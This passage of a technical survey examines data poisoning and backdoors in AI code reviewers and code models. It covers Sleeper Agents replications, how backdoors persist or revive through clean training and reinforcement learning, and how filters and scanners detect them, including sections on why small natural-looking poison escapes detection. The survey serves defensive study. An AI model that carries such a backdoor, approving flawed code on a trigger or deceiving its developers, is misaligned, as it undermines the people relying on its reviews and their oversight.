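Fine-tuning data for code reviewers provides such a contrast, because it contains thousands of ordinary code changes with correct verdicts in one format. The nearest parallel is Clarke and colleagues' experiment on a small image classifier, which learns from labels as a defect detector does. They put a mark on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The mark then nearly always made the classifier read those digits as 7. It had the same effect on other digits, which they had never poisoned, 9.8% of the time, and 60.5% of the time after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4. A trigger planted on one type of flaw might also work on other types, though a digit classifier is weak evidence for that.

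A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore conclude wrongly that it is harmless.

Lee and colleagues' work on defect detectors is still the best guide to how much poisoned data is needed to affect a reviewer trained on labelled code. In that work, 21 mislabelled functions had a measurable effect and 109 had a large one. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results are of the same order of magnitude, even though the models and tasks are very different. For a general model not fine-tuned on verdicts, 250 documents is better read as a lower limit than as an estimate of the number needed.

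### Sleeper Agents and its replications

A backdoor planted early in training has to survive any later fine-tuning and, usually, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and exploitable code when it gave the next. The behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor. Anthropic reported that backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained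 to reason about deceiving their developers.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training when they installed these backdoors, so their results are about how long a firmly established backdoor can last and don't show that an outsider could establish one.

Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models repeated a hostile phrase when the trigger was present. The researchers then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers written like a pirate. In the table, "Reasoned" means that the original training used answers a model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use training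 examples to adjust a model's parameters.

| Backdoored model | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, reasoned, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not reasoned, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, reasoned, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, reasoned, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not reasoned, Adam | Still there | Still there |

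Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, which supports the original finding. But contrary to that finding, backdoors installed with the reasoned answers were easier to remove, and the one that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The same researchers also tested three backdoored models made by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

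A backdoor that seems to be gone can return. When the researchers took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same clean training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that it was clean.

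### When clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoors at very different speeds. In pretraining, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Examples that contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. For a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had learned to switch into German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

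In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) had more success removing the poisoned behaviour with clean training. They taught Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, to put a fixed encryption key in its code whenever it received a particular request. An attacker who knew the key could read anything the code encrypted. The model could memorise keys of up to 100 characters exactly. After further fine-tuning on ordinary coding examples, no part of any key appeared in its answers.

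Lin and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*. Their test was stricter, since it required the exact key, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any code that was vulnerable in the intended way. The memorised text was also unlike anything in the clean data. Both reasons offer little reassurance about AI code reviewers. A model that forgets a few characters of a key has lost the backdoor, but an approval is a single word, which a model can hardly forget in part.

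Studies disagree on whether the effects of poisoning persist more strongly in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate after all the clean training rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite, with clean fine-tuning leaving about 40% of the bias in their smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, it cut a shift of 19.0 points to 2.6. The two attacks also taught very different behaviours, which may matter more than size. Hu and colleagues' attack taught a command tied to a trigger, while Graf and colleagues' taught a mild preference that applied everywhere. No one seems to have tested both behaviours in the same models.

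Hu and colleagues also found that their backdoor's attack success rate was low right after pretraining and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent. Testing a base model before adapting it could therefore miss a backdoor that works well afterwards.

### When later training strengthens one

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, showed that clean reinforcement learning can activate a dormant backdoor. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to give the models a slight tendency to consult a server controlled by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Because the server gave correct answers, consulting it earned high scores, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompts used in training and to between 13% and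 30% on unfamiliar prompts. With less poisoned data, the behaviour stayed dormant.

Once Qwen3-8B relied on the server, an attacker could also influence what it learned. In one test, the share of insecure code it wrote on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy a product advertisement that the server supplied, so safety training blocked at least one version of this attack.

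Whether training would strengthen a false approval in the same way depends on how the developer scores the reviewer. If the developer uses changes with known flaws, approving a flawed change lowers the score, so training should work against the backdoor, but only if the trigger appears in those changes. Scoring a reviewer by how rarely its users dismiss its comments is riskier, because the reviewer can score well by staying silent about flaws.

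### A reviewer fine-tuned on a poisoned base model

None of these experiments counted the false approvals of a code reviewer fine-tuned from a poisoned base model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models, then trained them on clean data as software-engineering agents, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent tried to send a file of credentials to the attacker.

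| Model size | Attack success rate before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the changes in the last column, which are one test up or down, mean little. The agents never sent the file in 100 matching tests without the trigger. Fine-tuning caused most of the reduction, and reinforcement learning neither removed the remaining backdoor behavior nor consistently made it worse. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further for the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

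An attacker who controls the weights can also design a backdoor to withstand later training. Zhan and colleagues made a second version of the 7-billion-parameter model for this purpose, and its backdoor kept a success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. However, installing the original backdoor in the largest model cut the share of a standard set of programming tasks it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who ran that benchmark before adopting the model would surely have noticed the drop.

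Backdoors that change verdicts may last longer than this. Those in PLBART and CodeT5 survived clean fine-tuning almost intact, although these were small models with a separate layer for verdicts. Published results for a poisoned base model after clean fine-tuning therefore run from under 10% to nearly 100%, which is too wide a range for a confident prediction about any particular reviewer.

A weakened backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but it is also harder to notice. Suppose a reviewer ordinarily misses 30% of flawed changes, and a leftover backdoor makes it approve 7% of the triggered ones it would otherwise have caught. Its miss rate on triggered changes is then

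30% + 7% × 70% ≈ 35%.

Even a tester who knew the trigger would need about 1,400 flawed changes per model to reliably distinguish a 35% miss rate from a 30% one. If the 7% figure were 20% instead, the miss rate would be 44%, and fewer than 200 changes would be enough. The attacker gains only 5 or 14 extra approvals per hundred attempts, and every rejected attempt leaves a flawed pull request on record. That is little help to an attacker who needs one particular change approved, but it may be enough for one who can submit many changes from different accounts.

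## Finding poisoned examples in training data

A developer who fine-tunes a reviewer can search the training data for poisoned examples, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data. Most automated methods compare the examples with one another and look for a group that is unusual in some way. Reading the examples one by one works poorly, because datasets are large and a poisoned example can look ordinary on its own.

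### Spectral signatures

The method that researchers have tested most often on code comes from image recognition. When a model processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers, h, that represents the example internally. Training makes h reflect whatever helps to predict the label, and a trigger predicts the attacker's label very well. The poisoned examples should therefore have representations that are close to each other and some distance from those of the clean examples.

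Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every example with one label, such as "sound", and record its h.
3. Calculate the mean of these representations and subtract it from each one.
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by ((h − mean) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
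6. Remove the highest scorers, do the same for the other labels, and train a new model on what is left.

The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects, which leaves a margin for error.

In a small example with invented numbers, a defect detector represents each function by two numbers. Six functions are labeled "sound", but one of them, function F, is flawed and contains a trigger.

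| Function | h | h − mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| B | (1, 6) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| C | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| D | (3, 4) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| E | (3, 6) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| F (poisoned) | (8, 5) | (5, 0) | 25 |

The mean is (3, 5). The first number varies much more than the second, so v is (1, 0) and each score is the square of the first number in the third column. F's score clearly stands out. A developer who expected one poisoned function would remove 1.5 functions, rounded up to two, and so would lose A or B along with F.

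In the original tests, which used small photographs, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified triggered images about as rarely as an unpoisoned model did.

Poisoned examples are harder to find in code because clean functions differ in many ways. Suppose the second number reflects a function's length, and the lengths vary more than before. A becomes (1, 1), B (1, 9), D (3, 1) and E (3, 9), while C and F stay the same. The greatest variation is now in length, so v is (0, 1). A, B, D and E each score 16, and F, the poisoned function, scores 0. Adding the squared distances along both directions gives F the highest score again, but only by 25 to 20. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi made a similar change when they adapted the method to code, and recommended using at least ten directions.

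### How much the settings matter

Later researchers mostly copied those settings and concluded that the method worked poorly on code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests whether the settings caused the poor results, using 28 combinations of settings and nine attacks on models that summarise Python functions. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

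| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed dead code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varying dead code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varying dead code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, the usual settings already stopped all three attacks. Better settings lowered the attacks' success rate in five of the nine cases, by an average of 50 percentage points, so some of the earlier pessimism was unjustified.

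But a real developer would struggle to find those settings, because the researchers found them by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a developer wouldn't know. The best number of directions also depended on how much of the data was poisoned. When 1% was poisoned, using ten or more directions cut the average attack success rate to 10.8%, while using three or fewer left it at 97.8%. When more was poisoned, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

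Removing most of the poisoned examples may also not be enough to stop an attack. In a smaller test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers poisoned 1% of the data with the fixed trigger. The filter removed over nine-tenths of the poisoned examples, leaving them at less than 0.1% of the remaining data, yet the attack still succeeded every time. The better settings halved the success rates of the other two attacks, to 50% and 12.5%. These round figures suggest that the test used few examples.

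### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar observation. A poisoned model may classify two functions as sound for different reasons, one because it looks well written and the other because it contains the trigger. The activations of the model's last hidden layer (the numbers it produces just before the verdict) should differ between the two.

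The developer trains the model, records these activations for every example, and compresses them to a few dimensions. An algorithm called k-means then divides the examples with each verdict into two groups, so that each example is close to the centre of its own group. It always produces two groups, even from perfectly clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

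- **Size.** In their experiments, clean data split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a much smaller group.
- **Fit.** A standard measure called the silhouette score is high when the data really does form two separate groups.
- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect group and asks it to classify that group. If it mostly disagrees with the labels, the group is probably poisoned.

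The retraining test gives the most direct evidence, but it depends on an accurate model. If a defect detector is right only about 60% of the time, its predictions will also differ from many correct labels.

K-means clustering separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean data on images and film reviews. Results on code have been much less consistent.

### Searching for unusual tokens

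A developer can also look for the trigger in the text itself. ONION, a method designed for ordinary prose, deletes each word in turn and flags it as a possible trigger if the rest of the sentence becomes much more predictable to a language model. This works badly on code because programmers invent names all the time. In one example from *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ONION flagged ordinary parts of a function and none of the trigger.

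Sun and colleagues' alternative, KillBadCode, adds up how much less predictable each token makes the code across the whole dataset. An odd name in one file means little, but one that makes hundreds of files less predictable is suspicious. The developer trains a very simple language model on a few clean samples, uses it to find the tokens with the largest totals, and removes every example that contains them. Across 20 combinations of attack and task, this removed all of the poisoned examples and an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. It can take as little as five minutes.

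Those attacks all inserted dead code or altered names, which left a repeated token to find. A coding-style trigger, like the one Ye and colleagues tested, may not repeat any unusual token.

### Poison without a trigger

Triggerless poisoning lacks the feature that all of these methods look for. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three defences against it. The training set paired 1,200 descriptions of Python tasks with code that performed them. Up to 20% of the pairs had insecure code that did the same job in place of the secure code, and nothing in their descriptions indicated the change.

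Improta reports F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. A perfect filter would score 1. With 20% of the data poisoned, the best result for spectral signatures was 0.34. That filter found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best, and one version flagged about 61% of the examples in completely clean data.

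Semgrep, a static analyser that matches code against known insecure patterns, did better than both because it looks for the flaw instead of the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Found | Missed | Clean examples flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.70 |

The number of false alarms fell as insecure code replaced secure code, which suggests that many had been on secure versions of the same tasks and that Semgrep was flagging code partly because of its subject. Improta recommends static analysis as a first filter. This seems reasonable, since checking 115 alarms to find 35 poisoned examples is manageable, but static analysis would miss a flaw it has no rule for.

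Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some assumption about the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. If code using one library is nearly always labelled "sound", the dataset could be poisoned, or the library could simply have careful users. The paper presents a detection method with guarantees, but they depend on the backdoor being the strongest feature in the data. That is unlikely to be true when an attacker plants a few subtle examples.

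### Why a few natural-looking examples escape

Tran and colleagues' analysis shows why the amount of poison matters. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, d the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations, and σ² the ordinary variance within each group. The poison adds about ε × d² to the variance along the direction between the two averages. If d is 11σ and ε is 5%, it adds about 6σ², enough to determine v. If ε is 0.1%, it adds only about 0.12σ², and v will probably follow some ordinary difference between functions.

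Spectral signatures are certain to separate the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

The formula guarantees that the method works at a distance of 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and 77σ when 0.1% are. The method can also succeed at shorter distances, but the task gets harder as poisoned examples get rarer.

The other two methods have the same weakness. K-means groups examples so as to keep them all close to their group's centre, so a handful of poisoned ones among thousands hardly affects where the groups divide. The other method adds up a total for each token, and a token that appears in only ten files is unlikely to reach a large one.

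Natural-looking poison reduces d and can escape detection even in large quantities. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on sets of 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones that closely resembled the clean ones to the model. Spectral signatures should have flagged about 135 images in each set, but in most sets the method caught none of the poisoned ones.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of a very small amount of poison in code, in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They attacked a retriever, a model that picks snippets from a code library for a second model to consult. They judged all three attacks they tested to be effectively undetectable when the library contained only ten poisoned snippets. They then gave the two older attacks more poisoned snippets, until these worked about as well as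 their own new attack did with ten. Spectral signatures, a detection method, caught 2% to 15% of the older attacks' snippets and none of the new attack's.

Activation clustering caught 55% to 75% of the new attack's snippets, but Li and colleagues don't report how much clean code it flagged. A method that flagged half of all snippets would catch about half of the poisoned ones by chance. The token search had this problem. It caught 55% to 70% of the snippets without identifying any of the triggers, and it flagged the same tokens when the library was clean.

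This experiment concerned a library that a model searches, not a reviewer's training data, but the detection problem is similar. Lee and colleagues' 21 mislabelled functions were about 0.2% of the functions labelled "sound" in their dataset.

### Owners who poison their own code

Some public code may be poisoned for reasons unrelated to code review. Programmers who object to AI companies training on their work can alter it so that a model learns badly from it. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this that leaves the software usable. They altered 191 functions in a popular Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

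A model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 31% of a set of programming tasks before fine-tuning and 38% after fine-tuning on clean code. When 10% of the fine-tuning code was poisoned, it solved only 20%.

Static analysis did not find the altered code. CodeQL, with 33 rules, gave identical alerts on the clean and poisoned versions of 984 programs. Xiao and colleagues also trained a CodeBERT model to recognise the poison, using a dataset in which half of the examples were poisoned. They found no usable threshold, because any setting that caught more poison also flagged far too much clean code. In the reported result, the model flagged all of the clean code. The table shows how four existing filters performed when 10% of the data was poisoned.

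| Filter | Poison removed | Clean code removed | Poisoned share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa, a filter for hidden watermarks in code | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |

DeCoMa removed more than half of the poisoned examples, but it also removed so much clean code that their share of the data hardly changed. Models trained on the data filtered by KillBadCode or DeCoMa still did worse than the model before any fine-tuning.

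Xiao and colleagues say that their poison is "not theoretically unremovable", and the detector they trained was small by current standards. They also tested only models that write code. A reviewer trained on the poisoned code might become less accurate overall, but there is no reason to expect it to approve a particular flaw, because the poison wasn't designed to cause that. A developer who found poison in a public repository would therefore need to determine its purpose before concluding that someone had targeted the reviewer.

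Owners who poison their own code, unlike attackers, have good reason to announce it, because a warning also deters unauthorised training. Xiao and colleagues recommend disclosing the poison in the project's documentation or licence and giving authorised users a clean copy. If owners follow that advice, developers can avoid much of this poison by reading the notices and excluding the code.

### What false alarms cost

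A filter that does well in laboratory tests can be nearly useless on a large dataset that contains very little poison. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, trained a detector, CodeGarrison, on clean code and on code altered by four methods to mislead a model. On a test set that was half poisoned, it caught 18,335 of 20,000 poisoned samples (91.7%) and wrongly flagged 751 of 20,000 clean ones (3.8%).

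Suppose a developer ran it with the same error rates on a million files, 250 of them poisoned:

poisoned files flagged: 91.7% × 250 ≈ 229

clean files flagged: 3.755% × 999,750 ≈ 37,500

Only about one flagged file in 165 would be poisoned. At two minutes per file, a person would need more than 1,200 hours to check all the flagged files. The real error rates could also be worse, because an attacker may use a method that is missing from the detector's training data. When Ghannoum and Ghafari left out each of the four methods in turn, the detector's accuracy stayed above 92% for three of them but fell to 60.9% for the fourth.

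Deleting everything flagged could remove examples that the reviewer needs. Filters tend to remove unusual code, and a static analyser removes code that looks insecure. A reviewer needs examples of both to learn what a flaw looks like. If the deletions were random, losing 4% of a large dataset would do little harm, and even KillBadCode's 8.3% might be acceptable.

For a reviewer's training data, it would make more sense to compare the analyser's findings with the labels. Examples labelled "flawed" are supposed to contain flaws, but a flaw reported in an example labelled "sound" could be a false alarm, an honest labelling mistake or poison. Such an example is worth checking because a wrong label harms the reviewer whatever its cause.

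### Making the attack more expensive

Even an unreliable filter can make an attacker's job harder. If a filter removes a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs m examples to survive has to plant about m / (1 − r). To have 21 survive, the attacker has to plant about 36 if the filter catches 41% of the poison and 210 if it catches 90%. Planting more examples makes the poisoned group easier to detect. Switching to a more natural trigger can also require more poison, since Ye and colleagues' style trigger needed more poisoned data than dead code did to work nearly as well.

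The extra difficulty matters less to an attacker who can plant thousands of examples, as the Qwen result suggests. Records of who supplied each example let the developer look for poison within each source. Twenty-one mislabelled functions are easy to miss among 21,854, but they would be obvious among 30 from one new account. A limit of five examples per account would force the attacker to use at least five accounts to plant all 21.

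Source records also reduce how many false alarms people have to check. Suppose that 2% of the million files came from new or little-known accounts, and that all 250 poisoned files were among them. Checking only the flagged files from those accounts would mean reading about 970 files instead of nearly 38,000, and almost one in four would be poisoned. An attacker could avoid this check by building up a good record first or taking over an established account, but either would take more effort than posting from a new account.

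## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

A company that has only a finished reviewer, not its training data, has to look for a backdoor by running the model or examining its weights. Running a large set of test cases rarely finds a well-made backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose a share p of all code changes contains the trigger, and a tester picks n flawed changes at random. Each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them lack it is

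(1 − p)^n.

If one change in 100,000 contains the trigger and the tester uses 10,000 changes, the chance that none of them contains it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. In that case, the reviewer passes with an ordinary miss rate. For a 95% chance of including at least one triggered change, the tester would need about 300,000 changes, each with a known flaw. If an attacker invents a trigger that appears in nobody else's code, no amount of random testing will find it.

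Including the trigger in one test change isn't enough to reveal the backdoor either. If a reviewer approves 30% of flawed changes even without the trigger, one more wrong approval looks like any other miss. The tester would need several triggered changes and a reason to group them together.

A common trigger, such as a formatting style, would appear in the test many times but could still go unnoticed. Suppose that 5% of changes use the style, and that poisoning raises a reviewer's approval rate on flawed changes in that style from 35% to 92%. Its overall miss rate would be about 33%, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned reviewer. A test of 10,000 changes could measure that difference reliably, but a buyer rarely has an unpoisoned copy for comparison, and two unpoisoned reviewers could easily differ by three points.

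Testing works much better against triggerless poisoning. If an attacker has trained a reviewer to approve missing certificate checks, testing the reviewer on a hundred code changes with that flaw would probably reveal the poisoning. The tester has to think of that flaw, but public lists of common flaws make this manageable.

### Scanning a model through its output

Some scanners search for a backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed text after a trigger will often complete that text when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT, a scanner designed for ordinary language models, uses this by starting the answers to many unrelated prompts with the same token, then repeating the test with other tokens. If the model continues the same way whatever the prompt, BAIT treats the continuation as the attacker's text.

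On ordinary text, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in tests on 153 models, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026). A score of 1 means perfect separation of poisoned and clean models, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Code causes two problems for this approach. A poisoned model can write the same flaw with different variable names each time, so BAIT sees no repetition. A clean model also repeats itself, for example when it lists the months of the year, and BAIT can mistake this for an attack. CodeScan, the scanner from *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, deals with both problems by comparing the structure of the code and then checking whether it is vulnerable:

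1. The defender names a vulnerability and collects 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code, each ending just before the point where a programmer could introduce it.
2. CodeScan adds the same candidate token to each piece and has the model continue, which produces 20 completions.
3. It removes comments and replaces names, values and arguments with placeholders, so that only the structure of each line remains.
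4. It groups the completions by structure, one line at a time, and follows a group for as long as its members stay similar.
5. It reconstructs the code that the group has in common, using a majority vote to restore details such as function arguments.
6. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, checks the shared code for the named vulnerability. If it finds the vulnerability, CodeScan flags the model. Otherwise the process starts again with the next token.

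In step 4, a group clearly dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next one. If 20 completions split into groups of 14, 4 and 2, for instance, CodeScan follows the group of 14. When no group dominates, it calculates the entropy of the split,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size. CodeScan stops following the completions if H is more than 85% of that maximum. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 reach 99%, so it would move on to the next token. Between these two cases, it follows the two largest groups.

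CodeScan's developers tested it on 117 models, 111 with about seven billion parameters and six with 14 to 34 billion. The attacks included TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, and the poisoned models wrote one of three kinds of vulnerability, with or without a trigger. CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98, and it flagged every poisoned model in the main comparison. It averaged about an hour per model, compared with four and a half for BAIT.

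CodeScan wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models, compared with 70.4% for BAIT. Even 7.4% is a problem when screening a large collection. If 10 models out of 1,000 were poisoned and CodeScan caught them all, it would also flag about 73 clean ones, so only about one in eight flagged models would be poisoned. The 7.4% is also imprecise because it is based on only 27 clean models.

Much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the vulnerability check, while the structural comparison mainly saves time. When the developers skipped the comparison and gave all the completions to GPT-5 mini, the system still found every poisoned model, but it took three times as long and had a false alarm rate of 11.1%.

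AI reviewers have become much better at spotting disguised flaws. In the same experiments, GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws in samples disguised to get past it, while GPT-5 mini found 94.7%. The benchmark contained only vulnerable code, so it doesn't measure false alarms, but CodeBreaker's disguises clearly offer less protection than they did in 2024.

A defender who uses CodeScan has to name the vulnerability in advance, so a model that passes may still write code with a different one. More importantly for code review, CodeScan audits models that write code, and a reviewer's verdict, such as "approve", contains no distinctive code for it to reconstruct.

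Hasan and Hossain's own method needs even less information. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt and repeatedly gives the model its own last answer as the next input. The text drifts towards the material used in fine-tuning, which may include a trigger. They tried this on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each, and exposed the backdoor in five of the models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

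A single starting prompt found the backdoor 19.2% of the time. If each prompt had the same independent chance of success, 20 prompts would find 1 − 0.808^20 ≈ 99% of backdoors. But no prompt found the backdoor in one of the six models, so more prompts don't help equally with every model. The test also depends on recognising the malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors printed explicit malicious text. A wrong approval would be much harder to recognise in a drifting conversation that contains no code change to check it against.

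Another method, ICLScan, may be easier to adapt to reviewers. The tester puts worked examples in the prompt, a small minority of which pair a new, harmless trigger with the suspected behaviour. A clean model follows the majority, while a backdoored model tends to pick up the new trigger as well. According to Hasan and Hossain, ICLScan achieved nearly perfect precision and recall with only 10 to 20 queries per model. The tester has to know what kind of behaviour to look for, as someone testing a reviewer does. However, ICLScan was designed for models that generate text, and it might work less well on one that chooses between two verdicts.

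### Searching for the trigger

*ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, tests whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. The researchers made about 800 backdoored models from six base models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

One group of these models is fairly similar to a poisoned reviewer. They label prompts "safe" or "unsafe", and the backdoor makes them label harmful prompts "safe". The table lists the strongest backdoor of this kind for each base model.

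| Base model size | Harmful prompts labelled "safe" without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 1% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 14% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 1% | 15% |
| 12 billion | 0% | 70% |
| 70 billion | 8% | 96% |

The middle column comes from the backdoored models, so it isn't an unpoisoned baseline. The results show that a model with 70 billion parameters can learn a false verdict roughly as well as one with 1 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model was the hardest to poison, so resistance doesn't depend on size in any obvious way.

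The researchers first tried gradient-based search. This method starts with a few arbitrary tokens and calculates which replacements would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, then repeats the process many times. The search never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It generally ranked high where the backdoor worked well.

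These results show that a defender can pick out the trigger from a list that contains it, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. A real defender wouldn't know which trigger to include. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, a list of 24,000 random tokens would include a given single-token trigger only 24% of the time. The researchers also inserted the candidates at the position used in training, which a defender wouldn't know either.

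A defender could try all 100,000 tokens, which would take about 15 million test prompts per model. But testing all ten billion ordered pairs of tokens would take 1.5 trillion prompts. A trigger that depends on coding style or subject matter may not correspond to any short list of tokens.

The ranking is also unreliable for models that are easy to mislead. In one four-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another classifier, with seven billion parameters, the trigger ranked 23rd. Code reviewers could present the same problem, because a planted trigger will be hard to distinguish if many irrelevant additions also make the reviewer more lenient.

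*ToxScreen* describes a way to remove many of these false leads. The method measures how strongly the model's normal refusal behaviour depends on its parameters, with and without each candidate trigger. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence more than ordinary jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that reduced it by at least a fifth removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the triggers. A tester needs the model's weights and an existing list of candidates to use this method.

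On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, backdoored models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than clean copies trained in the same way, although their average scores across four benchmarks hardly differed. The researchers suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but the defender in their scenario has no clean copy to compare against.

### Traces in attention and memorised text

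Microsoft released research in February 2026 on a scanner that builds its own list of possible triggers. This would remove the main limitation of the *ToxScreen* ranking. The scanner uses three signs of a backdoor:

- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw attention largely independently of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
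- **Memorised poison.** Language models memorise some of their training data. When Microsoft prompted backdoored models with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, they often reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too. A search can therefore succeed without finding the exact wording.

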